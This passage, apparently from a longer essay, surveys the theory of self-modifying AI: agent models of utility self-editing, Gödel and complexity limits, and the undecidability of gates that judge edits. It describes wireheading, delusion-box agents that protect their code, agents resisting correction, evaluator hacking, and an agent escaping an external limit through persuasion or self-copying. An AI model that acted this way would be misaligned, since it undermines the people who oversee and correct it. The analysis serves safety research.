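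Perrier puts this in algebra. Let U be an update to the system, D the tests that tell its features apart, and R its description of itself, all treated as operators on the system's states. Two operators commute if the order in which they apply makes no difference. If U and R commute, updating and then describing gives the same result as describing and then updating. Perrier's main theorem is that when R is built out of D and parts that U doesn't disturb, any mismatch between U and D generally passes on to R. For R = D², for example,

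UD² − D²U = (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU),

so if the brackets aren't zero, the whole is zero only when the two terms happen to cancel or vanish. Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to whatever an outside observer chooses to hold fixed.

The theorem is essentially the product rule, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that a system's self-description behaves like an operator built in this way. Perrier acknowledges that the algebra doesn't rule out a fixed marker of identity, and shows only that a marker preserved by both U and D must meet an extra condition. The practical problem doesn't depend on the algebra. Suppose an agent checks each successor against 100 questions, and one of its edits rewrites the questions. A successor that passes the new test might have failed the old one, and only someone who kept the old questions can find out. Or suppose the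 agent writes two modified copies of itself and both pass. Nothing inside the system determines which of them is the original agent, and Perrier thinks a rule for deciding has to come from outside.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent deciding whether to make an edit needs a forecast of what its successor will do and a way to score that forecast. Everitt, Filan and colleagues model this decision in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent chooses an action and a policy, which is a rule that will pick the next action based on everything that has happened so far. If the agent chooses its current policy again, it makes no edit. A utility function u scores each step between 0 and 1. Each step's score is weighted γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). In a second version,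 the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any edit at any time.

A relative of the diagonal argument does apply here. The agent picks policies by name, and there are always more policies than names. If the names are program texts, the unnamed policies are those that no program computes. This limits which behaviours have a program, but it doesn't rule out any program as a choice.

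The three kinds of agent differ in how they value an edit:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but forecasts as though its current policy will go on choosing the actions, whatever edit it makes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, and takes into account that the new policy will be the one choosing.

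Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and earns reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the text interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ is 0.9, so the maximum total is 10. By the original utility function, playing properly earns 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. After the edit, every move scores 1 under the new function, so the successor plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step by the original one, for a total of 1. If the agent plays one last proper move as it makes the edit, its total by the original function is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

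| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about staying switched on to keep receiving its score. They prove that the ignorant agent is indifferent between edits, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent declines the edit. They also prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would act worse after some observation would lower the expected total utility, because every observation has some probability of occurring, so an optimal agent doesn't make that edit. It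 can still make harmless ones, such as a change that gives the same answers faster, or one that would cause bad behaviour only in situations that never arise.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. According to Everitt and colleagues, this holds only if the agent foresees what its edits will do and judges them by its current goals. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that some optimal policy never edits itself. This doesn't rule out self-destructive edits, because the result also holds for the ignorant agent, for which wrecking itself is just as optimal.

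The ignorant agent is also a problem for the typicality argument. It plans perfectly by its own standard, but that standard gives it no reason to avoid texts that would break it. So being an effective agent isn't enough to make self-destructive edits improbable.

The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do, which leaves out the step where theorems about predicting programs might matter. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers got the utility function wrong. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it will want to stop learning and keep the values it has.

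### When the environment can edit the agent

A realistic chess agent could leave its utility function alone and instead alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with agents modelled on AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. They give each agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its own inputs however it likes. They also make the agent's code part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it.

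"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares agents that seek reward, a set goal, accurate predictions, and knowledge. The delusion box, which lets an agent make up its own inputs, undermines all of them except the knowledge-seeker, presumably because made-up inputs teach it nothing. The reward-seeking agent ends up behaving like one whose only task is to preserve its own code. This makes sense because once the box guarantees full reward, a change to the code is the main thing that could end it. This agent protects its code but no longer does anything its designers wanted, so an agent's reluctance to edit its code doesn't show that it still serves its original purpose.

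A follow-up by Orseau and Ring, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), drops the boundary between agent and environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Perrier notes that this raises the question of which part of the overall computation is the agent.

### Where a lasting rule has to sit

An agent's designers may want it to keep some rule through every edit. Zhang and colleagues point out in their Corollary A1 that edits can remove a rule stored in the program, along with any evaluator that guards it. They therefore class the evaluator's veto as a policy rather than a structural constraint. The evaluator affects which of the reachable programs the agent becomes, but not which programs are reachable.

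Everitt and colleagues give what amounts to an example, though they don't present it as one. Designers often include a rule that makes a learning agent try a random action now and then, so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Random actions usually lower the expected score, so a realistic agent may edit the rule out while preserving the utility function it used to judge the edit.

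One response is to write the rule into the utility function, which would give a realistic agent a reason to keep it. But the agent would defend a badly worded rule just as firmly, and the protection would still depend on the agent's evaluation and the accuracy of its forecasts.

The outside boundary that Zhang and colleagues call for could be hardware, a separate runtime system or an institution. For instance, a bank could use a separate computer, which the agent can't access, to block any transfer above a limit. Even if the agent edited itself to ignore the limit, the transfer would still fail.

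How much this achieves depends on what the agent can write to, which may be more than its official permissions suggest. The chess agent's interface, for example, was only meant to carry moves. An agent might also persuade someone with access to raise the limit, or start a copy of itself on a machine whose transfers don't go through the checker. The checker also can't stop the agent's goals from changing, because it only stops transfers. A rule about goals is much harder to enforce from outside, because someone would first have to work out the goals from the agent's code or behaviour.

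## Can a program escape incompleteness by rewriting itself?

A program can't escape Gödel's theorem by editing itself. Each time it adds its system's Gödel sentence as an axiom, the enlarged system has a new one. The program could go on adding these sentences forever, but that wouldn't help. Although the theorem is about a fixed set of axioms, it also applies to the program's whole history of edits.

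### One fixed program can run the whole history

When a program edits itself, the processor still fetches and executes instructions by the same rules. A second program, a simulator, can store a copy of the machine's memory as data and apply those rules to it. When the original program overwrites its code, the simulator updates its copy. The simulator's code never changes, even if the original program replaces every line of its code.

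The simulator can also print every arithmetical statement that any version of the program proves. If the program gets no input, or only input that some other program could generate, this printout is a computable list of every arithmetical statement it will ever prove. Let H be the set of statements on the list together with their logical consequences. A computable list of axioms is enough for Gödel's theorem, because the list can be turned into axioms that a program can recognise. (The nth statement A is replaced with n copies of A joined by "and". A checker counts the copies and runs the list as far as entry n.) So if H is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, some arithmetical sentence is never proved by any version of the program. Adding more axioms doesn't help, because the simulation already includes every axiom the program will add.

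A program that rewrites itself can't compute anything that a fixed program can't. A contributor called Denis (2008) made this point on the SL4 mailing list, in the thread *A model of RSI*, replying to Matt Mahoney's draft paper on self-improving programs. Denis called self-rewriting "only an illusion" and compared it to a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and keeps its pending moves on a stack. Someone could treat the stack as a program that keeps changing, but the program solving the puzzle stays the same. Mahoney agreed that code and data can't be told apart. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because the text in memory does change.

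The argument works only if the sequence of edits is computable. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) argues that as an AI system's reasoning theory grows, T₁ ⊆ T₂ ⊆ …, every sufficiently expressive theory in the sequence still leaves some logical tasks unresolved. This is true of each theory but not always of the sequence as a whole. For example, let Tₙ be PA plus the first n true statements of arithmetic, in order of length. Each Tₙ is incomplete, yet every true statement of arithmetic is included in some Tₙ. No program could generate this sequence, because it would have to identify which statements are true.

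### Adding consistency, stage by stage

The usual way to extend a theory T is to add Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus Con(Tₙ). If T₀ proves only truths, so does every later theory, and each one proves something that the previous one couldn't.

The chain can continue past the finite stages. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, and the first infinite one is ω. Let T_ω combine the axioms of all the finite stages. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₙ. If T_ω proved Con(T_ω), some Tₙ would prove it too, and so prove its own consistency, which no consistent Tₙ can do. So the program can add Con(T_ω) to get T_ω₊₁, and keep going. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows the same chain from ZFC up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, the first ordinal that no program can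 describe.

Turing (1939) studied such chains in order to overcome incompleteness, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998). Since a program can't store infinitely many axioms, it has to use a *notation*, a finite text that describes a stage. A notation for ω can be a program e that lists the stages below it. Many programs list stages with the limit ω, and Con(T_ω) refers to the axioms through whichever program e the theory uses, so what follows from Con(T_ω) depends on how e is written.

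Turing proved that for any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test, some notation for ω+1 gives a theory that proves it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, applied to Goldbach, goes like this:

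1. Write a program e that, on input n, tests the even numbers up to n. If they all pass, e outputs the ordinary notation for stage n. If one fails, e outputs the notation for the stage after e's own limit. (The recursion theorem lets e mention its own text.)
2. Let L be the theory at e's limit, and let L⁺ be L plus Con(L). If the conjecture is true, e just lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, so L is at stage ω and L⁺ at stage ω+1.
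3. L⁺ proves the conjecture as follows. If there were a counterexample, e would list L⁺ among the stages that make up L. L would then prove Con(L), and so would be inconsistent. But Con(L) is an axiom of L⁺, so there is no counterexample.

This is much less useful than it looks, because L⁺ proves the conjecture even if it is false. In that case L contains L⁺ and both are inconsistent, so you have to know whether the conjecture is true before you can know whether to trust L⁺. The infinite chain is also unnecessary, since the same encyclopedia entry gets the effect in one step from a strangely worded list of axioms. For Goldbach's conjecture, the list would be "the axioms of PA, plus 0=1 if the conjecture fails". If the conjecture is true, this is exactly PA's list, but the statement that the list is consistent implies the conjecture.

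Turing hoped his chains would prove statements of the form "for every x there is a y", such as "there are infinitely many twin primes". They used *local reflection*, which adds "if T proves A, then A" for individual statements A. Such chains prove only what follows from PA and the true "every number passes" statements, so they miss some truths of the form he wanted. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used *uniform reflection*, which adds "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)" for each formula φ. He showed that every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof at some notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

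*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) shows how far the chain has to go. If a true statement begins with "for every" and has 2n+1 alternating quantifiers, an ordering of length ωⁿ+1 is enough. So a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…" needs at most ω+1. The paper allows any computable ordering that is provably linear in PA, which is less restrictive than requiring Turing's notations.

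A self-rewriting program could therefore prove any given truth of arithmetic if it picked the right notation, but no computable rule picks the right one every time. Pakhomov and colleagues note that no single notation is enough to prove even all the true "every number passes" statements, because Gödel's theorem rules out a consistent, computably enumerable theory that proves them all. Trying every notation would include some that aren't genuine, which would lead to a contradiction. If the program uses only notations that its current theory can prove genuine, it is following a computable rule. The simulator can follow that rule too, so the program is back inside H.

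Feferman also found infinite paths through the notations along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. Anyone who could identify such a path could therefore identify the arithmetical truths without it.

### Lucas and the machine that adds its Gödel sentence

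In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that minds aren't machines. On his account, any machine that proves arithmetical statements corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove but a person can see is true. A second machine built to prove that sentence has a new Gödel sentence of its own, and so does a third.

Lucas considered the objection that a machine could also find Gödel sentences, since the procedure is mechanical. He imagined a machine with a "Goedelizing operator", which adds the Gödel sentence of its current system, then that of the enlarged system, and so on without end. He replied that even infinitely many new axioms must come from some finite rule, so the machine with the operator is still a machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. This part of his argument is correct, and it is the simulation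 argument applied to one way of editing axioms.

The problem with the comparison is that the person has to know the system is consistent, because Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Hartley Rogers raised this objection, and Lucas answered that people may rely on informal arguments for consistency. That's reasonable for PA, but much less so for an arbitrary machine or for a system that is supposed to contain everything the person believes about mathematics. Grigoryan replies that people see the truth of Gödel sentences only for systems they can describe from outside. *The Unprovability of Consistency* adds that believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" isn't enough, because the person would also need to know exactly which formal system generates those beliefs.

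Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that people withdraw their mistakes when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent system proves everything. He also claimed that a mind can take its own performance into account without needing a new part, while a machine can't do so without becoming a different machine. A self-editing program does become a different machine, but one fixed program can simulate the whole series of versions, so the series is still one machine. To outdo every such machine, Lucas's mind would have to keep naming stages at higher and higher ordinals. There is no evidence that people can do this reliably, and Turing's proof shows that checking even one ordinal notation can require solving an open problem.

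### Installing an axiom doesn't show that it is true

A program can easily edit itself to prove more, but the edit doesn't by itself give good reason to believe the new axioms. For example, a program can "prove" Goldbach's conjecture by adding the conjecture to its axioms, and it could "prove" the negation the same way.

If PA is consistent, a program could add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" and never run into a contradiction, because PA can't refute it. The new theory even proves its own inconsistency while remaining consistent. The axiom could do practical damage if the program starts a search only after proving that the search will finish. The program could now prove that a search for a contradiction in PA will finish, start that search, and be stuck in it forever.

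Adding Con(PA) is a better edit because of the reasons for trusting PA in the first place. Anyone with good reason to think that PA proves only truths has equally good reason to accept Con(PA), and the same reason supports the later steps in the chain. But if the starting theory was false, all the later ones are too.

Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as axioms. If one leads to a contradiction, the machine drops it and adopts its negation. Lucas objected that the machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence and never drop it, because it would never lead to a contradiction. He also thought that Gödel's method would apply to any rule for generating axioms, even provisional ones.

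Lucas's first objection is sound, but the second isn't quite right. Suppose the machine goes through every statement of arithmetic in order. It accepts each one unless it finds a contradiction with PA and the earlier statements it currently accepts, in which case it switches to the negation. If PA is consistent, the machine changes its verdict on each statement only finitely many times, and the final verdicts form a complete, consistent theory. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no program can list the final verdicts. The machine eventually reaches all of them, but it has no general way to identify which are final.

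So a program that revises its axioms can, in a sense, escape incompleteness, but some of its final verdicts must be false. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetic formula picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, whereas a formula can pick out this program's final verdicts. Self-editing isn't essential here either, since a fixed program could keep the same provisional list as data.

### A million rewrites add about 20 bits

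There is also a limit on how much information a program can add to itself. Suppose the program is closed, with no input and no coin flips. Let P₁ be its first version and Pₙ its nth. Running P₁ in the simulator and stopping at version n reproduces Pₙ exactly. Writing K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, this gives

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂n + lower-order terms.

The lower-order terms cover the simulator, whose length is fixed, and roughly 2 log₂log₂n bits to mark where the number n ends. For a million rewrites, log₂n is about 20, and marking the end takes about 9 more bits. For a billion, log₂n is about 30. Even if the rewrites have replaced every line of a very large program, someone who has the original needs only the version number to recover the result.

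In 2010, Mahoney proved a bound on how quickly a self-improving program can gain complexity. As Yampolskiy explains in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Mahoney defined such a program as one that outputs a better program for reaching a fixed numerical goal, which then outputs a better one, and so on. If the first program is held fixed, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

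The bound does limit some proofs. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent, computably axiomatised theory with basic arithmetic has a number L such that the theory can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is above L. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that for ZFC and programs in Python, L is under 10,000. So ZFC can't prove that generating an atom-by-atom film of the universe's first billion years takes a Python program longer than 10 kilobytes, though the film surely requires one.

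The same reasoning applies to a closed rewriter's whole history. A short program could run the history until some version proved "string s has complexity above L", then print s. If L is large enough, that program is less than L bits long, so the proved statement is false. The rewriter could install such a statement as an axiom, but the first one it installed would be false for the same reason.

Yampolskiy's conclusion about knowledge doesn't follow, because complexity doesn't measure speed or usefulness. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. Its complexity is nearly the same after one game as after 10²⁰ games, since the descriptions differ only in the number of games. But the version that has played 10²⁰ games is far more useful to someone who wants a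 strong opponent right away.

A better program can also be a simpler one. Another commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them, and the other uses the equation for a parabola with the ball's starting position and velocity. The second program is shorter and predicts better. A string of random noise has about the highest complexity possible for its length, but it is useless as a program.

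Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). If a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner, then the winner, however intricate, is no more complex than the program. This is because complexity doesn't measure the work of running the simulation, which is the hard part. A closed program can use its rewrites for this sort of work, finding consequences of what it already contains and faster ways to compute them.

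### What outside data and coin flips change

If the program reads m bits from outside, the bound rises by about m bits. This matters most for facts that the program's starting text doesn't settle. For example, a program with no outside input can't learn the result of a hidden coin flip however much it improves itself, but it could learn the result from one bit of data.

Mathematics is different, because a closed program with unlimited time and memory could generate every possible message and work out its own response to each. Yudkowsky concludes that observation can't easily supply justified mathematical knowledge that was out of reach in principle. He imagines a light in the sky that flashes correct answers to the halting problem. To learn from it, a program would have to start out trusting the light, and the light would have to be reliable. This may be slightly too strong, since the program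 could check each "halts" answer by running the program it refers to, and so build up a track record for the light, though it would have no general way to check "runs forever". In practice, limits on time matter more. A proof from outside can be very useful if the program could check it in a minute but would have needed a century to find it.

Coin flips raise a program's complexity as fast as data does, but they don't dependably extend the list of theorems. Suppose a coin-flipping program has a positive chance of listing exactly the set S. Then after some finite run of flips, its chance of listing S is above one half. A program without coins can store that run, simulate all the ways the flips could continue, and print a statement once more than half of them (weighted by probability) have printed it. This program lists exactly S. So if a self-editing program has any positive chance of listing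 a certain set of theorems using coin flips, a fixed program can list the same set without them.

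## Can a program tell in advance whether an edit is an improvement?

Most possible edits would ruin a program, so a program that edits itself needs a way to choose among them. The usual way is a gate, a check that determines which edits are installed. For example, an AI agent might run a test suite on each proposed version of its code and install only the versions that pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can be right about every proposal if it must always give an answer and the proposals can be any programs. A gate can be right every time if each evaluation has a time limit, but the question it answers is then a different one.

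### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Call the current program p and the proposed successor q. A score J measures how good a program really is, with no limit on how long it runs, so J may not be computable. The successor is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate V is a program that takes the code of p and q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

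Moser and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that no gate is both sound and complete, even for a score as crude as J(p), which is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and suppose some gate V is both sound and complete. Now write a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

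1. Run V on the text of p and the text of q itself.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

The recursion theorem lets q use its own text, and q halts because V does. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

Anyone can work out q's score by running V on q and seeing the verdict. One could even build a second gate that copies V but has the right answer about q written in as an exception. The second gate would then misjudge a different candidate, much as a system that gains its Gödel sentence as an axiom has a new Gödel sentence.

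The proof also works for less crude scores, such as a success rate on a benchmark or the average reward an agent earns in some environment. It needs only a score determined by a program's behaviour and two programs with different scores. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if V accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if V rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because whether q is better than a fixed p depends only on q's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to derive a similar result about whether a program reaches some minimum level of performance. So although a program can edit itself into any text, no procedure can determine in general which texts are worth installing.

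Moser and colleagues add to Rice's theorem an explicit candidate, q, that predicts the gate's verdict and makes it wrong. They see this as a formal version of *evaluator hacking*, in which whatever proposes the edits learns to satisfy the gate instead of improving the program. The comparison is fair, but the problem is undecidable even without such candidates. The program in the proof of Rice's theorem runs a on input i and then outputs 1. It never consults the gate, yet it is an improvement exactly when a halts on i. If a designer somehow stopped candidates from predicting the gate, that would rule out q, but there would still be no gate that judged all programs of this kind correctly.

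Another option is to drop the requirement that the gate always finishes. If p is known to score 0, the gate can run each candidate on input 0 and accept it once it outputs 1. This gate accepts every improvement and nothing else, but it may run forever on a candidate that never finishes.

### Is it easier to find one improvement than to judge them all?

A self-improving program only needs to find one better successor, so it doesn't have to evaluate every possible one. Moser and colleagues model this with a *searcher*, which receives the current program p and the code of a procedure that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must always halt, and it returns either one of the proposals or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

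This looks like a much lighter task, particularly as the searcher can study how the proposals come about. Theorem 2 is that no searcher can do it for every list. Given a searcher S, the proof uses a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of p, which scores 0. On input 0, q runs S on this very list. It outputs 0 if S returns q, and 1 if S returns anything else. (The recursion theorem is needed again, so that the code generating the list can refer to itself.)

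If S returns q, then q scores 0, so S fails because q is not an improvement. If S doesn't return q, then q scores 1, so the list contains an improvement and S has to return one. The only other program on the list is p, which is no better than itself, so S fails whether it returns p or nothing.

That list contains only two different programs, so the whole difficulty already arises in choosing between a single candidate and the status quo, even without many proposals to search through.

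### Coin flips, secrecy and memory

Real gates are more complicated than V. A reward model (a neural network that scores outputs) may involve randomness, its weights may be secret, and a reviewer may remember earlier proposals. Moser and colleagues consider these variations and find that none produces a gate that is always right.

Suppose first that the gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. A program without coins can simulate the gate on each of the finitely many possible sequences of flips and give the more probable verdict. That program would always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out, so the coin-flipping gate can't exist either.

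Keeping the gate's code secret has more practical value, because a proposer that can't read the code can't write the candidate that runs it. But the gate would still be wrong about that candidate if it were proposed, and the secret tends to leak. A proposer can learn to predict a gate by querying it, watching which proposals it accepts, or reading its comments. The same holds for automated research systems in which one model writes code and another reviews it, since a single program can simulate the whole system.

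Giving the gate memory changes which candidate it gets wrong, but it still gets one wrong in every state it can reach. With its memory held fixed in any of those states, it is equivalent to a gate without memory, so Theorem 1 applies.

A gate that consults a person is not a program, so the theorems don't cover it. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to ground some decisions outside the automated loop. But this gap in the theorems' coverage isn't evidence that people are better at judging edits. If some program could reproduce the person's verdicts, the gate would be computable, and some candidate edit would defeat it.

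### What a time limit brings back

In practice, tests have a time limit. Let the timed score J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can compute this by running p for T steps. Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues gives a brute-force searcher that is sound and weakly complete for the timed score. It generates the first B proposals, skipping any that take too long to generate, runs each for up to T steps, and returns the first one whose timed score is higher than p's. If there is none, it reports that it found nothing.

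The limits can be arbitrarily large and can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts. It needs limits on both running time and the number of proposals. Without a time limit, it can't always judge even a single proposal, as the previous proof showed. If there is a time limit but the list is endless, the proposals could be copies of p until some program a halts, and "output 1" after that. To determine whether the list contains an improvement, the searcher would have to determine whether a ever halts.

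The self-referential candidate q fails under a time limit because it is too slow. It runs the gate to get the gate's verdict, and the gate runs q for up to T steps. A program's simulation of itself never reaches the end of its own run, so q misses the deadline. Its timed score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. No version of q could use a shortcut to the verdict either, because if it predicted the verdict in time and did the opposite, the gate would be wrong about a timed score, which it never is.

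If q is left running past the deadline, however, it eventually computes the gate's rejection and outputs 1. By the true score, q was therefore an improvement, and the gate was wrong to reject it. The time-limited gate is always correct about the timed score, but Theorem 1 still applies to it when edits are measured by the true score.

Agents that act in an environment need more conditions than a fixed number of moves, because choosing a single move could take forever. Moser and colleagues also require finitely many possible actions and observations, a cap on computation per move, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. Fractions matter because no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal if it can only approximate them. Without exact fractions, a cautious gate can still accept an edit when its approximations show a gain above some fixed margin.

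### Three accepted edits that make a program worse

A gate that is perfect for the timed score can accept a series of edits that each make the program worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a score that counts how many of n tasks a program gets right. With six tasks, for example, the first version p₀ might solve all of them but take just over the time limit on each. Each edit then makes one task fast and breaks another.

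| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three edits because each one raises the timed score, but the final program solves half of the problems the first one did. The gate can't detect this loss because the lost answers had always come too late to count toward the score. The example involves no self-reference and no proposer trying to fool anyone.

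How much this matters depends on how the program will be used. If nobody would ever wait longer than the time limit, p₃ is the best of the four and the "true" score is the wrong one to use. For a program that works on hard problems overnight, the timed score is badly misleading.

The damage in this example is also bounded. Every answer that counts towards the timed score also counts towards the true score, so a program with a timed score of 3 has a true score of at least 3. If the score subtracted points for harm, the timed score would not guarantee a minimum true score, because a program could pass every timed test and do something terrible one step after the limit.

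Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for each edit and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. With a limit long enough for the slow answers, the scores in the table would be 6, 5, 4, 3, and the decline would be obvious. Undoing it would require a saved copy of p₀. How quickly a program can decline if its proposer adapts to the schedule of long tests is an open question.

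### Will a safe program still be safe after its next edit?

An edit that isn't an improvement might still be worth making if it is safe. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that safety can't be predicted either. He treats safety as a behavioural property and self-editing as a procedure Φ that always halts and turns each program x into its successor Φ(x).

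His main theorem assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, not on how the original's code was written. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that the rule Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and its successor Φ(x) have the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status as its successor is a behavioural property that some programs have and others don't.

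That much is correct. But Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if x is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He calls such systems narrow, and infers that no general system can be certified safe for good. His own example shows that this doesn't follow.

In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input. The edit keeps the program's answer to input 0 and makes the successor run forever on every other input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at its first edit, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the successor of every program known to be safe. But no algorithm can decide whether any given program was safe before the edit.

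A small change to the example also gives a system that keeps changing and stays safe. Suppose the edit adds 1 to every answer a program gives, unless the program answers 0 to input 0, in which case its successor runs forever on every input. This rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's assumptions. If the first program answers 1 to every input, its successor always answers 2, the next one 3, and so on. The behaviour changes with every edit, yet a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input.

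A weaker version of his conclusion is true. Say that a program is safe if it answers "no" to input 0. Suppose its answer to input 1 is the text of a second program, and the edit makes the edited version run that second program to the end before answering input 0. If the original program is safe, the edited version is safe exactly when the second program halts, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. So for some ways of editing, no general method can predict whether safety will survive. Whether this limit applies to a particular system depends on which edits it makes.

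### Restricted edits and proofs for each edit

Designers can restrict a program to edits already known to be safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a few components proved safe and a few operations proved to preserve safety. Anything built from these is safe, and there are infinitely many such systems. A program that edits itself using only these operations can keep changing forever without anyone having to check the results. However, it can't make useful edits outside the permitted set, even if they are safe.

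Gumbau Mezquita concedes that if the permitted transformations are few enough, the rule may never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and his theorem then doesn't apply. He describes this restriction as giving up some capacity for self-improvement, which is fair, but the system can still change a great deal.

He is less persuasive about checking edits one at a time. He accepts that a program could pause after each edit until someone has verified the new version, but he argues that a chain of such certificates never certifies lasting safety. But if the first version is safe, and no later version runs until a checker has accepted a proof of its safety, then every version that runs is safe, provided that the proofs are sound and the edits leave the checker in place. Nobody has to predict which edits will have proofs. This arrangement doesn't guarantee progress, since the program might reach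 a version from which it can't prove any further edit safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI do the checking leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss something, he says, and one that is strong enough will be a general, self-modifying AI that needs its own supervisor. A proof checker is a counterexample. It is a short program that never needs to change, and it can check proofs about far more complicated programs if something else finds the proofs.

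His other general result is about testing. Suppose that at stage t a verifier tests a program on inputs 0 to t and passes it if all the answers are right. The program at each stage can be right on every input up to t and wrong on every input after it, so every version passes even though it is unsafe. He extends this to any verifier that checks only a finite set of a program's answers and never rejects a program that gets them all right. This is a good reason not to rely on test scores alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, where the instruction to behave differently above t would be visible.

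### Does it help that real computers are finite?

All the undecidability proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no computer has. Melo and colleagues use this fact to show that, for some AI models, it is decidable whether the model always behaves acceptably. If a model always halts and its input is L bits long, someone can run it on all 2^L inputs and have a judging procedure examine each answer. Ordinary neural networks qualify because they perform a fixed number of operations and then stop.

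Checking every possible input becomes impractical as inputs get longer. There are about a million 20-bit inputs, but about 10³⁰¹ 1,000-bit inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs without having to predict them, provided the check itself is correct, and they regard writing a good check as the main difficulty.

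They also warn that a loop can undo the guarantee. A language model that produces a limited amount of text always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. They propose forcing the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

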